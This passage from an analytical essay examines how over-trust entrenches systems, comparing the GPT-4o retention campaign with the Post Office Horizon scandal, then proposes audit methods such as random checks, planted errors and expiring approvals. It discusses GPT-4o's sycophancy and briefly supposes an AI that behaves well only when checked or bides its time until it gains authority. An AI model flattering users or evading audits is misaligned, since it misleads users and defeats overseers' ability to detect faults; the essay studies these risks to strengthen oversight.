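Lai rightly treats this as an association, and part of it may come from the method. Lai says the word lists do not overlap, but the examples include "removed without consent" in the list for coercion and "consent" in the list for rights. The automated method also found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a complaint about lost choice. Still, a sudden removal with no alternative would anger many people whatever they thought of GPT-5, and some of the protest was probably about how OpenAI made the change.

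### Did the users misjudge GPT-4o?

OpenAI had published an account of the April failure, and shortly before GPT-5 came out it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It therefore knew a good deal about the model's faults when it brought GPT-4o back, which it did because subscribers wanted it. If over-trust entrenched GPT-4o, it was mostly the subscribers who trusted the model too much, rather than OpenAI.

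There is some reason to think that the #keep4o users misjudged GPT-4o. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted flattering models more and often described them as objective or honest. Many #keep4o posts credited GPT-4o with kindness and support without judgement, and one user said it had saved them from anxiety and depression. Someone who takes a model's praise of her novel as affection or an honest opinion might want the model less after learning that it praises nearly everyone's novel.

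But many of these users may have known what they were getting. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and then complained about its manner. Someone who uses a chatbot for brainstorming can judge the ideas for herself, and someone who finds it comforting can tell that she feels better without knowing why it responds as it does. Only one of the 1,482 posts showed over-reliance on the model for decisions, although people seldom describe themselves as over-reliant. The attachment is also not unique to GPT-4o. A few days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

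Both readings can be true of the same person, since she may know that the model flatters her and still overrate its advice. The counterfactual test depends on how many protesters would have changed their minds. Suppose OpenAI restores a model whenever at least 1,000 subscribers threaten to leave, and 1,500 do. If a fifth of them would drop the demand on learning the truth, 1,200 would remain and the model would still come back. If two-fifths would, only 900 would remain, so over-trust would be the reason the model came back. Nobody has measured that share for GPT-4o, and it can't be worked out from Lai's posts, which show how people felt about the model but not how they would have felt if they had known more.

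I lean towards the second reading for people who used the model for creative work, but I am undecided about those who used it as a confidant.

GPT-4o's eventual retirement does not settle the matter either. OpenAI made newer models warmer and most people moved to them, but it did not report that users had changed their minds about GPT-4o. If users mistook its warmth for good judgement, they could do the same with the newer models, although OpenAI says that GPT-5 is less sycophantic.

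### How Horizon's figures became proof

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. It did not learn from data, and its faults were ordinary programming errors. Its history is useful here because long litigation and a public inquiry have produced an unusually full record of what the Post Office knew about the system and when.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record their sales and cash. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt. Many paid from their own savings. Hundreds of people were also prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting, most of them by the Post Office itself.

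Subpostmasters reported early on that the figures were wrong, but Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed a shortfall. They had to pay it or sign accounts they did not believe, and a signature could later support a charge of false accounting. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and each guilty plea then looked like further evidence that Horizon's figures were right.

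Suppose theft and mistakes cause 100 large shortfalls a year and software faults cause another 50. An organisation that blames branch staff for every shortfall will record 150 careless or dishonest subpostmasters and no software faults. It would still record no software faults if they caused 500 shortfalls. This is selective feedback again, except that here the missing evidence existed, in the form of complaints.

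A single complaint was weak evidence, since a thief would also have reason to blame the computer. Suppose a complaint is 1.2 times as likely if Horizon is faulty as if it is sound, and an investigator starts out 99% confident that it is sound. One complaint lowers her confidence to 98.8%. If she starts each new case at 99% again, she can hear hundreds of complaints and never doubt the system. If she instead pooled 50 independent complaints, the odds would go from 99 to 1 that Horizon is sound to about 92 to 1 that it is faulty. Many subpostmasters have said that the Post Office told them nobody else was having problems, which would have discouraged them from pooling their complaints.

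### The presumption that computers work

The courts might have corrected the Post Office, but English law gave them a reason to accept Horizon's figures. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

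A defendant can rebut the presumption that the software was working. According to the EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, she has to show that it may not have been, and the other side must then prove that it was. In practice, the presumption works like a very high prior that only the defendant has a reason to challenge. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have lowered it.

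Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010, with the help of an expert witness. Her lawyers asked for more of Fujitsu's records and did not get them. The jury convicted her of theft and the judge sent her to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 other people.

The presumption is a rule that a judge can apply without believing that a particular computer works. But lawmakers adopted it because they thought that computers were generally reliable and that faults would usually show. So courts treated Horizon as reliable because of a belief about computers in general, though few people in court had examined the system.

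### What the Post Office knew

In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of dozens of branches. According to notes of the meeting, if the bug became widely known, it could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Prosecutions dwindled, but the Post Office kept defending Horizon.

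The Post Office was still doing so when 555 claimants sued it. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* (2019), the parties asked the court to decide a list of technical questions, including whether Horizon had bugs that affected branch accounts. In the High Court's judgment in *Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), handed down on 16 December, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records from outside the branch without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

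The judge criticised the Post Office's reasoning as much as the software. According to the Law Gazette, he called the Post Office's response to one former subpostmaster's evidence "simple institutional obstinacy". He compared its case to maintaining that the earth is flat.

It is less clear how many people at the Post Office believed what they were saying. Marshall (2020), in *Denialism*, treats the affair as a case of denial and quotes a definition that describes denial as a choice. The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some senior and junior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation continued to claim that its data was always accurate. "Should have known" covers both people who trusted Horizon and people who avoided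 finding out. After years of prosecutions, escalation of commitment would have given both groups a reason not to look for errors.

The counterfactual test therefore gives different answers for different people. Correcting the beliefs of judges and juries would have changed a great deal, because few would have convicted someone on evidence from a system that they knew could show a false shortfall, but it would have changed nothing for a manager who already knew about the bugs. Horizon was thus entrenched as evidence against subpostmasters, and would have been even if nobody at the Post Office had believed in it.

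Horizon lost its authority in court but stayed in use as accounting software. The Post Office was still running its branches on a later version in 2025, long after the system's history was widely known, because efforts to replace it had fallen behind. It also stayed in use because later versions were more reliable and because of the cost of switching.

### Repairing the damage and changing the rule

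In 2024 Parliament quashed many of the remaining convictions by statute, an unusual step. The law did not cover the Department for Work and Pensions' prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, which the Post Office had supported. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of these cases was still unfinished.

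The presumption has been slow to change. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on it from 21 January to 15 April 2025, and in September 2026 the government's website still listed the call as closed. The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI and algorithms, but not evidence that a device merely records. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the ministry's concern that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked correctly could slow cases down.

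Restoring the old rule might not solve the problem. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption that followed it are both outdated. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform. It cites reports in August 2025 that the courts service covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost or appear lost. A different presumption would have helped Misra only if it had also led someone to disclose Fujitsu's records.

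### Comparing the two

| | GPT-4o after August 2025 | Horizon as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief mattered | Users who wanted it back | Judges and juries, and those at the Post Office who believed in it |
| What the belief was about | Its judgement and its apparent goodwill | The accuracy of its figures |
| What kept it in place | Attachment, working habits and the threat of lost subscriptions | The presumption, control of the records and the Post Office's stake |
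| What ended it | Newer models with similar appeal | A judgment, after subpostmasters combined their evidence |

Subpostmasters knew from daily experience that Horizon made mistakes, but they had no power to restrict it. Giving them more say would have shortened the affair. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, had enough influence to bring the model back, which prolonged its use even though OpenAI knew about its sycophancy. Whether that was a bad result depends on which reading of the users is right.

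Trust in Horizon also harmed the people who contradicted it, which trust in GPT-4o did not. If Horizon was right, the subpostmaster must have been careless or dishonest, so people who over-trusted the system gave too little credit to subpostmasters who disputed it. This did not depend on anyone's view of Horizon's intentions, good or bad. The same could happen with an AI system that flags people for fraud or cheating, whenever the accused cannot see how it reached its conclusion.

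We can't learn how often over-trust entrenches AI systems from two cases chosen because they are well known. We know about Horizon because the subpostmasters eventually won, and about GPT-4o because its users were vocal. This choice leaves out systems whose faults nobody has discovered and the many that someone quietly fixed or dropped, so we don't know whether it makes entrenchment look more or less common than it is. Nor did anyone measure what people believed, tell them the truth and see what they then decided. We can infer with some confidence what the courts would have decided in the Horizon trials, because a conviction needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, but we can only guess what people would have decided about GPT-4o.

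## How to detect entrenchment

To apply the counterfactual test to a system still in use, an investigator has to find out what the people who decide its role believe about it, how well it performs, and whether correcting their beliefs would change their decision. No single measurement covers all three, so a convincing case needs several.

### Predictions and audits

An investigator can start by asking the overseer to predict the system's error rate, then compare her answer with an independent audit. For example, she might predict that a diagnostic tool will be wrong in 2% of next month's cases. Before the audit starts, she should write down her prediction and what counts as an error, or she could later say that she meant only serious ones. She should also write down the highest error rate at which she would keep the tool, given what it would cost to replace.

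Suppose an overseer would accept an error rate of up to 5% from a tool, and before an audit she predicts a rate below that. If the audit finds 10%, she has been trusting a tool she would have rejected had she known its error rate, and this kind of mistake can entrench a system. If the audit finds 4% and she predicted less, she over-trusts the tool but would keep it anyway. One wrong prediction may be an honest mistake, so evidence of bias requires predictions from many overseers, or about many systems, that mostly err in the same direction.

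Asking people how confident they feel is a poor way to find out whether they catch an AI's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers wrote Python functions with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed the defect in only 28 of these tasks, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) similarly found that a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

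### How many cases to check

To save effort, an organisation may ask staff to check only the cases in which the system reports low confidence. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. It reports high confidence in 8,000 and gets 8% of them wrong. It reports low confidence in the other 2,000 and gets 18% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%, but staff who check every low-confidence case will find 360 errors and miss 640. An auditor should therefore draw cases at random from all 10,000. She can check more of the high-stakes cases if she knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results to correct for it.

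If a system errs in a fraction *e* of cases, then

chance of no error in *n* random checks = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A system that errs in 10% of cases has a 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, chance of making no errors in 44 checks. A clean result would therefore be strong evidence against an error rate that high. It would not rule out an error rate of 5%, because a system with that rate has about a 10% chance of passing all 44 checks.

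After 300 checks with no error, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, she would find no errors in 300 checks at most about 5% of the time.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all without an error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the audit does find errors, a larger sample narrows the estimate. With ten errors in 100 checks, the true rate is probably between roughly 6% and 17%; with 30 in 300, it is probably between roughly 7% and 14%. The auditor should fix the number of checks in advance. In the earlier 20-case calculation, an overseer who checked only two cases kept an unsound system.

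Auditors should also reach their own answers before they see the system's, which can sway them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) illustrates this risk in its test of an AI that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy. The AI's scores differed by an average of 0.85 points from the consensus of 12 experts who had not seen them, but by only 0.55 points from reference scores set by a researcher who had read the AI's comments.

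The AI may have swayed the researcher, but it may also have been right where the experts were wrong. In a biology video, it flagged that the narrator put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed. An auditor can allow for both possibilities by recording her own answer before seeing the AI's, then noting any change.

### Errors that random checks miss

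As the table shows, random checks quickly become impractical as errors get rarer. Suppose again that unsound systems cause a disaster in 1 case in 1,000. Ruling out that rate takes nearly 3,000 clean checks, or six years of patients at a clinic that sees 500 a year. An error rate also counts a fatal mistake and a trivial one equally, unless the auditor records severity separately.

If a system behaves well only when it expects a check, auditors can get around this by choosing which cases to review after the system has finished them. But a system with bad aims might misbehave only on the few occasions when it has most to gain. If it misbehaves in 5 cases out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. If it is waiting until it has more authority, its current records won't contain any misbehaviour.

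Auditors may also fail to recognise an error when they see one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes AI-generated research look correct to human judges, so reviewers are unlikely to catch the errors that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because neither reviewing an agent's output nor testing the agent beforehand can reliably catch its errors. If auditors recognise only half of all errors, 300 clean checks rule out an error rate above 2%, rather than the 1% they would rule out if auditors recognised every error.

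### Planted errors

An investigator can plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The airport records how many of these each screener detects. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who detects too few must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

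Screeners detected 88% of the planted objects at the airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). This rate may overstate how well they would detect real threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the planted images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Someone who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

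The same method works for people who review AI output, as long as someone removes the planted errors before anyone acts on them. Dong and colleagues altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points and showed them to the 12 experts, who knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct scores. (The second figure is needed because a reviewer who disputed everything would catch every error.) They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They caught 40% of the scores that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous. This fits the Greek teachers' deference to harsh grades, although with so few errors the difference could be chance.

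The experts seldom changed their scores after seeing the AI's, whether the AI's score was correct or a planted error. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that people often notice a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already scored the videos, so when the AI's score was wrong, they were often right to keep their own.

Reviewers may do much worse once they have come to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually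 often, so these figures may not apply to real hospitals.

A catch rate applies only to errors like the planted ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. Planting errors also makes reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that was present in only 10% of displays. People tend to miss rare targets, but the students missed fewer of the real ones when the researchers added displays with planted targets. In a further experiment with two target letters, this helped most with the letter the researchers planted more often. A hospital that plants errors may therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers normally catch.

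Planted errors measure over-reliance, not over-trust, since a reviewer may miss an error because she is tired or lacks the expertise to see it. Combined with the real errors that reviewers find, they can also help to estimate how often the system errs. If reviewers catch 44% of planted errors and find real errors in 4% of outputs, the true error rate is about 4% / 0.44, or 9%, provided the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

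### Changing the label

An investigator can test whether reviewers defer to a system because it is an AI by showing them the same outputs under different labels, as the experiment with the Greek teachers did. She collects outputs she already knows are right or wrong and randomly tells each reviewer that an output came from a colleague or from an AI. She then compares how often reviewers correct the errors, and how often they wrongly change correct outputs, under each label.

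Small organisations will struggle to get a clear result. If reviewers correct 50% of the errors they attribute to a colleague and 40% of those they attribute to an AI, the investigator needs about 390 reviews under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The outputs must also be plausible under both labels, since reviewers may recognise an AI's style.

If reviewers check the same work differently when it is labelled as the AI's rather than a colleague's, they are responding to the source as well as the content. This may be reasonable, because they should look less hard for a kind of error that the AI makes less often than their colleagues do. Checking both the same way doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, because they may check both badly. To study the entrenchment of one system, it would be more useful to label the output as coming from either the current system or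 a rival that the organisation is considering.

### Raw and corrected records

Reviewers who fix a system's errors also improve its apparent record. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes that organisations base a system's authority on its raw outcomes, before anyone corrects them, and keep a separate record of corrected outcomes to show the quality of the finished work. If the raw success rate is *r* and reviewers fix a fraction *c* of the errors, then

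corrected success rate = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*.

In Azevedo's main example, *r* is 0.667 and *c* is 0.70, so the corrected rate is 0.90 and the system appears 35% better than its raw record. Part of this gap arises because the system is right 80% of the time, but Azevedo lowers this to 0.667 on the assumption that old evidence loses its relevance. With *r* at 0.80, the corrected rate would be 0.94, and the system would appear about 18% better than it is.

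The two records matter most when an overseer is thinking of reducing review. Suppose a system is right 55% of the time and reviewers fix 65% of the errors in the outputs they check. If they check everything, the corrected success rate is 84%. An overseer who credits the system alone for that 84% might halve the checking, and the rate would drop to 70%. To keep the rate at 80%, reviewers would have to check about 85% of outputs.

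Raw outcomes are harder to record than corrected ones. Someone has to save each output before a reviewer edits it, then find out whether it was right. Azevedo suggests doing this for a sample of outputs, or running the system separately on the same work without using the results. The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from simulations that make the same assumptions as its formulas, so we don't know how well it would work in a real organisation.

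A system with a poor raw record may still be worth keeping, since the system and its reviewers may together do better than any available alternative. In that case, the corrected record justifies keeping both. The raw record is the right basis for deciding whether the system can work with less review.

### Measuring over-reliance on language models

Researchers usually measure reliance by comparing a person's answers with the AI's. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but this includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. To exclude those cases, researchers can ask for an answer before the person sees the AI's and count how often she switches to it, a measure they call the switch fraction. For numerical answers, they use

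weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

Someone who first estimates 40, sees an AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how good the AI's advice is. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which of the AI's answers were wrong and calculate reliance on those separately.

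These measures suit an AI that gives one answer to one question. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a later version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, explains why they often fail for language models. A conversation may have no single moment of decision, a reply can be partly right, and questions about careers or relationships may have no agreed answer. The paper suggests measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, how the model's influence changes over a conversation, and whether people rely more on the kinds of answers that are more often correct.

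It also proposes counting people as over-reliant when they rely on a model and don't get the outcome they wanted. This would confuse over-reliance with bad luck, because a person who sensibly follows a model that is right 95% of the time would count as over-reliant in the other 5% of cases.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people rely on confidently worded answers, about 65% on average, by how often a model gives confident answers that are wrong. The estimated risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and less accurate model. This method uses the same reliance rate for confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so it overstates the risk for anyone who can spot some of the errors.

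Researchers can also look for signs of over-reliance while people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information. In the trip-planning task, people whose plans contained more of this false information tended to copy whole paragraphs without editing them, about five or six times a minute. Those whose plans contained less copied less often, edited what they pasted and tended to read the task carefully first.

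Liu and colleagues criticise measures based on results because they cannot distinguish sensible reliance from blind compliance. But they identified their own behavioural signs by comparing them with the amount of false information in people's final work, so the signs may share this weakness. They also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might be cut if they did not take the task seriously, which may have increased reliance. More activity does not mean more careful checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent more of their time not typing than those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

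Ibrahim and colleagues answer the objection that there is little evidence of widespread over-reliance by arguing that this is partly because there are no good ways to measure it. That is a good reason to develop better measures, but it does not show how common over-reliance is.

### Setting the line for withdrawal in advance

An investigator can also ask the overseer what evidence would make her withdraw the system, then see whether she keeps to her answer. The answer should name a result, a sample size and a date, such as "we will withdraw the tool if more than 5% of 300 random cases in March are wrong". If she says no result would change her mind, she may be almost certain the system is sound, or she may be unable to replace it. Asking what she would do if replacement cost nothing can help to distinguish the two.

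Suppose the audit finds an error rate of 8% and the overseer then raises her limit to 10%. She may have a good reason, such as the only rival supplier having just closed or the auditor having graded some cases wrongly. The investigator can ask whether she would have accepted that reason before she knew the result, and whether she would apply it to a rival system. If she also rechecks the auditor's grading only when the result is bad, she is probably protecting the system.

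If an overseer moves the line she set for reducing the system's role, this shows that bad results have not changed that role, but not why. She may still over-trust the system because she doesn't believe the audit, or she may believe it and want to avoid admitting a mistake. To find out, the investigator should ask her for a new prediction. If she still predicts a 2% error rate after an audit found 8%, she has not changed her belief, although she may also be defending her decision. An unmoved line is only weak evidence against entrenchment if the system never comes close to it.

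### Justified reliance, false belief or cost

Together, these measurements can distinguish entrenchment from other reasons for keeping a system. Each overseer in the table has stated the highest error rate she would accept given the real cost of replacing the system, and the highest she would accept if replacement were free.

| Her prediction | Audit result | Limit at real cost | Limit if replacement were free | Likely explanation |
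|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 4% | Justified reliance |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 4% | Over-trust without entrenchment |
| 2% | 10% | 5% | 4% | Entrenchment through false belief |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 4% | Lock-in through switching costs |
| 2% | 10% | 20% | 4% | Over-trust, but cost alone would keep the system |

The last overseer would be easy to misdiagnose, because her belief is badly wrong but correcting it would not change the system's role today.

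These explanations depend on what overseers say they would do. When many organisations use the same system, an investigator can come closer to running the counterfactual test. Suppose she audits a tool that 40 hospitals use, finds serious faults, and sends the results to 20 of the hospitals, chosen at random. Six months later, 11 of those 20 have restricted the tool, compared with 3 of the other 20. The difference suggests that about 40% of the hospitals were giving the tool a role they would have restricted had they known about its faults. With so few hospitals, the real figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 67%. The 40% estimate could also be too low if some hospitals did not believe the results.

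Such an experiment withholds information from half of the hospitals, which is hard to justify if the faults endanger patients. If the investigator cannot inform every hospital at once, she can randomise the order in which she tells them and compare those she has told with those still waiting.

### Who should audit

The overseer has to supply the predictions and the limits, because the investigator wants to measure them. Someone else should choose the cases, grade them and decide whether to publish the results. An overseer who over-trusts a system may not see why difficult cases need examining, and one who approved the system has an incentive to avoid them.

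The system's vendor has the expertise to audit it but also an interest in keeping the contract. An outside firm is a better choice only if neither the overseer nor the vendor can dismiss it for reporting bad news. Hospitals could audit each other's tools, but if they all use the same one, they may share a mistaken belief. The auditor needs direct access to the raw records, which defendants in the Horizon cases lacked.

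People harmed by a system have the strongest reason to look for its errors, and they may know where to look, as the subpostmasters did. But complaints are not a random sample, and people who have lost money or a job may blame the system for errors it did not make. Their reports are most useful for choosing which kinds of case to examine more closely, but estimating the error rate requires a random sample of cases.

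Auditors can over-trust a system too, particularly if they use it in their own work. One safeguard is to plant errors in the cases auditors grade and publish the share of planted errors they catch alongside the error rate they report.

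## How to correct beliefs and withdraw authority

An overseer may keep a system after a bad audit because she doubts the result, or because her organisation can no longer work without it. Better evidence might change her mind, but it won't bring back the staff who used to do the work. Someone also has to make sure the system can be withdrawn, preferably in a way that works even if she still trusts it. Attempts to correct beliefs often fail. For example, AI-written research guidelines did not help people judge GPT-4's answers, and labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

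### Labels that identify bad systems

Economists call a product a "lemon" if buyers can't tell that it is bad before they buy it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels help people avoid AI lemons. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

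After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct and then saw ten new systems, so they couldn't find a good one and stick with it. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones, so a low label always meant a bad system.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a random system with a high label is right | Decisions people delegated | Extra correct answers in ten, with labels |
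|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Earlier research suggested that people would get about 55% of decisions right on their own. When nine systems were bad, people delegated a third of their decisions to systems that would probably do worse than that. People without labels underestimated the number of bad systems when there were six or nine and overestimated it when there were three. Feedback on 30 decisions barely improved their estimates.

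Labels did not significantly change how often people delegated (the table combines people with and without labels), but they helped people choose better systems when they did delegate. A label can therefore reduce the damage from over-trust without making anyone more cautious about AI in general. It also weakens the premise that people's beliefs err in a system's favour, because it gives them some evidence about each system before they use it.

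The labels were truthful because the researchers wrote them. In a real market, someone has to pay for testing and stop developers from publishing only their best results. Labels also help the bad systems that earn high ones. Suppose six of ten systems are bad, and two of those six get high labels along with the four good systems. If people choose at random among the systems with high labels, each of those two bad systems gets a sixth of the choices instead of a tenth.

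### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

In selective prediction, an AI system withholds some of its answers and leaves those decisions to the user. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. The test patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. Each clinician chose treatments for three patients without AI and then for six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition.

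The researchers randomly assigned 125 of the clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they hid the wrong scores behind a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The table covers the conditions whose scores the second group could not see:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who did not need a treatment but got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
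| Patients who needed a treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians missed as many necessary ones as when they saw the wrong advice. In this illness, a missed treatment may be the more harmful error. All the clinicians in this group had confirmed beforehand that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the patient did not have it. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily.

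The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference between them and the later cases. The method also worked better here than it could in a hospital, because the researchers used known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. A real system would have to estimate which scores were wrong, so it would hide more correct scores and show more incorrect ones.

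Selective prediction stops people from relying on a system in the cases where reliance would do most harm. It doesn't correct their over-trust, and it could make it worse. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and hides nine of those answers. Users see 91 answers, of which 90 are right, so the system looks 99% accurate. That is true of the answers it shows, but an overseer who doesn't count the hidden answers too might conclude that the system no longer needs to hide any, which would be a serious mistake.

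### Warnings, training and independent judgement

Warnings have had mixed results. In one experiment, they made people somewhat more likely to notice an AI's mistakes, but in a study by Li and colleagues, they led participants to reject too much good advice.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) proposes that an AI assistant should adapt to how much each user trusts it. For instance, the assistant could explain its advice when trust is low, which may lead the user to consider it more carefully, and present reasons against its own answer when trust is too high. This would address both under-trust and over-trust, but the assistant would need to know how much trust it deserves. An overconfident assistant would conclude that a sensible sceptic trusts it too little and would try to persuade her.

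Reviewers can protect their judgement by recording their own answer before they see the AI's, as auditors should. They can then compare the two, which lets experience correct their beliefs about the AI. A reviewer who works out every answer herself saves no labour by having the AI, but doing this for a random tenth of cases would take a tenth of the work and still produce regular evidence.

The way an AI offers help may matter more than any warning. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes research by Buçinca and Gajos, who used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, to find better ways for an AI to assist people. In many cases, people with this assistance did better than either people or the AI alone. The researchers also think such methods could help people keep their skills.

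### Authority that expires

An overseer who trusts an AI system too much can usually keep it in use by doing nothing. If the system's approval lapses unless renewed, she has to produce evidence to keep using it. The approval should also lapse when the vendor updates the system, because the old evidence concerns a different version.

Suppose a hospital's approval of an AI system ends each year unless an outside auditor checks 60 random cases and finds no more than two errors. Assume, as in the earlier 20-case example, that sound systems err in 1% of cases and unsound ones in 10%. A sound system then passes about 98% of the time and an unsound one about 5%. If 80 of a hundred systems are sound, about 78 sound systems and one unsound one would pass. With the running example's payoffs, keeping only the systems that pass gives a total of about +69, compared with −100 for keeping all of them.

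The overseer's belief doesn't affect this calculation. Even if she is 99% sure that the system is sound and thinks the audit is a waste of money, she will lose the system without it. Expiry therefore prevents her confidence alone from extending the system's authority, and forces the organisation to collect evidence that ordinary experience may not provide.

About one sound system in five would fail at least one of ten annual reviews through bad luck. Auditors could check a second sample of 60 cases whenever a system failed. This would prevent almost all of these mistaken failures, but it would double an unsound system's chance of passing to about 10%.

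Expiry achieves nothing if the overseer can extend the approval with a signature. Someone else should control extensions, and each system should have a limited number of them. The default when the evidence is unclear also matters. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, includes a hypothetical case in which the head of an AI company asks an AI whether to pause development. In the suggested reply, the AI recommends considering a 90-day pause with set criteria and asks under what conditions the company would stop. But if the 90 days do not settle the matter, the company only reassesses. Under an expiring approval, it would have to stay paused until it had the evidence to resume.

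### Authority for one task at a time

An organisation can also approve a system for particular tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that tasks nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter limits than drafting an email. It adds that a task needs less trust if someone can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof.

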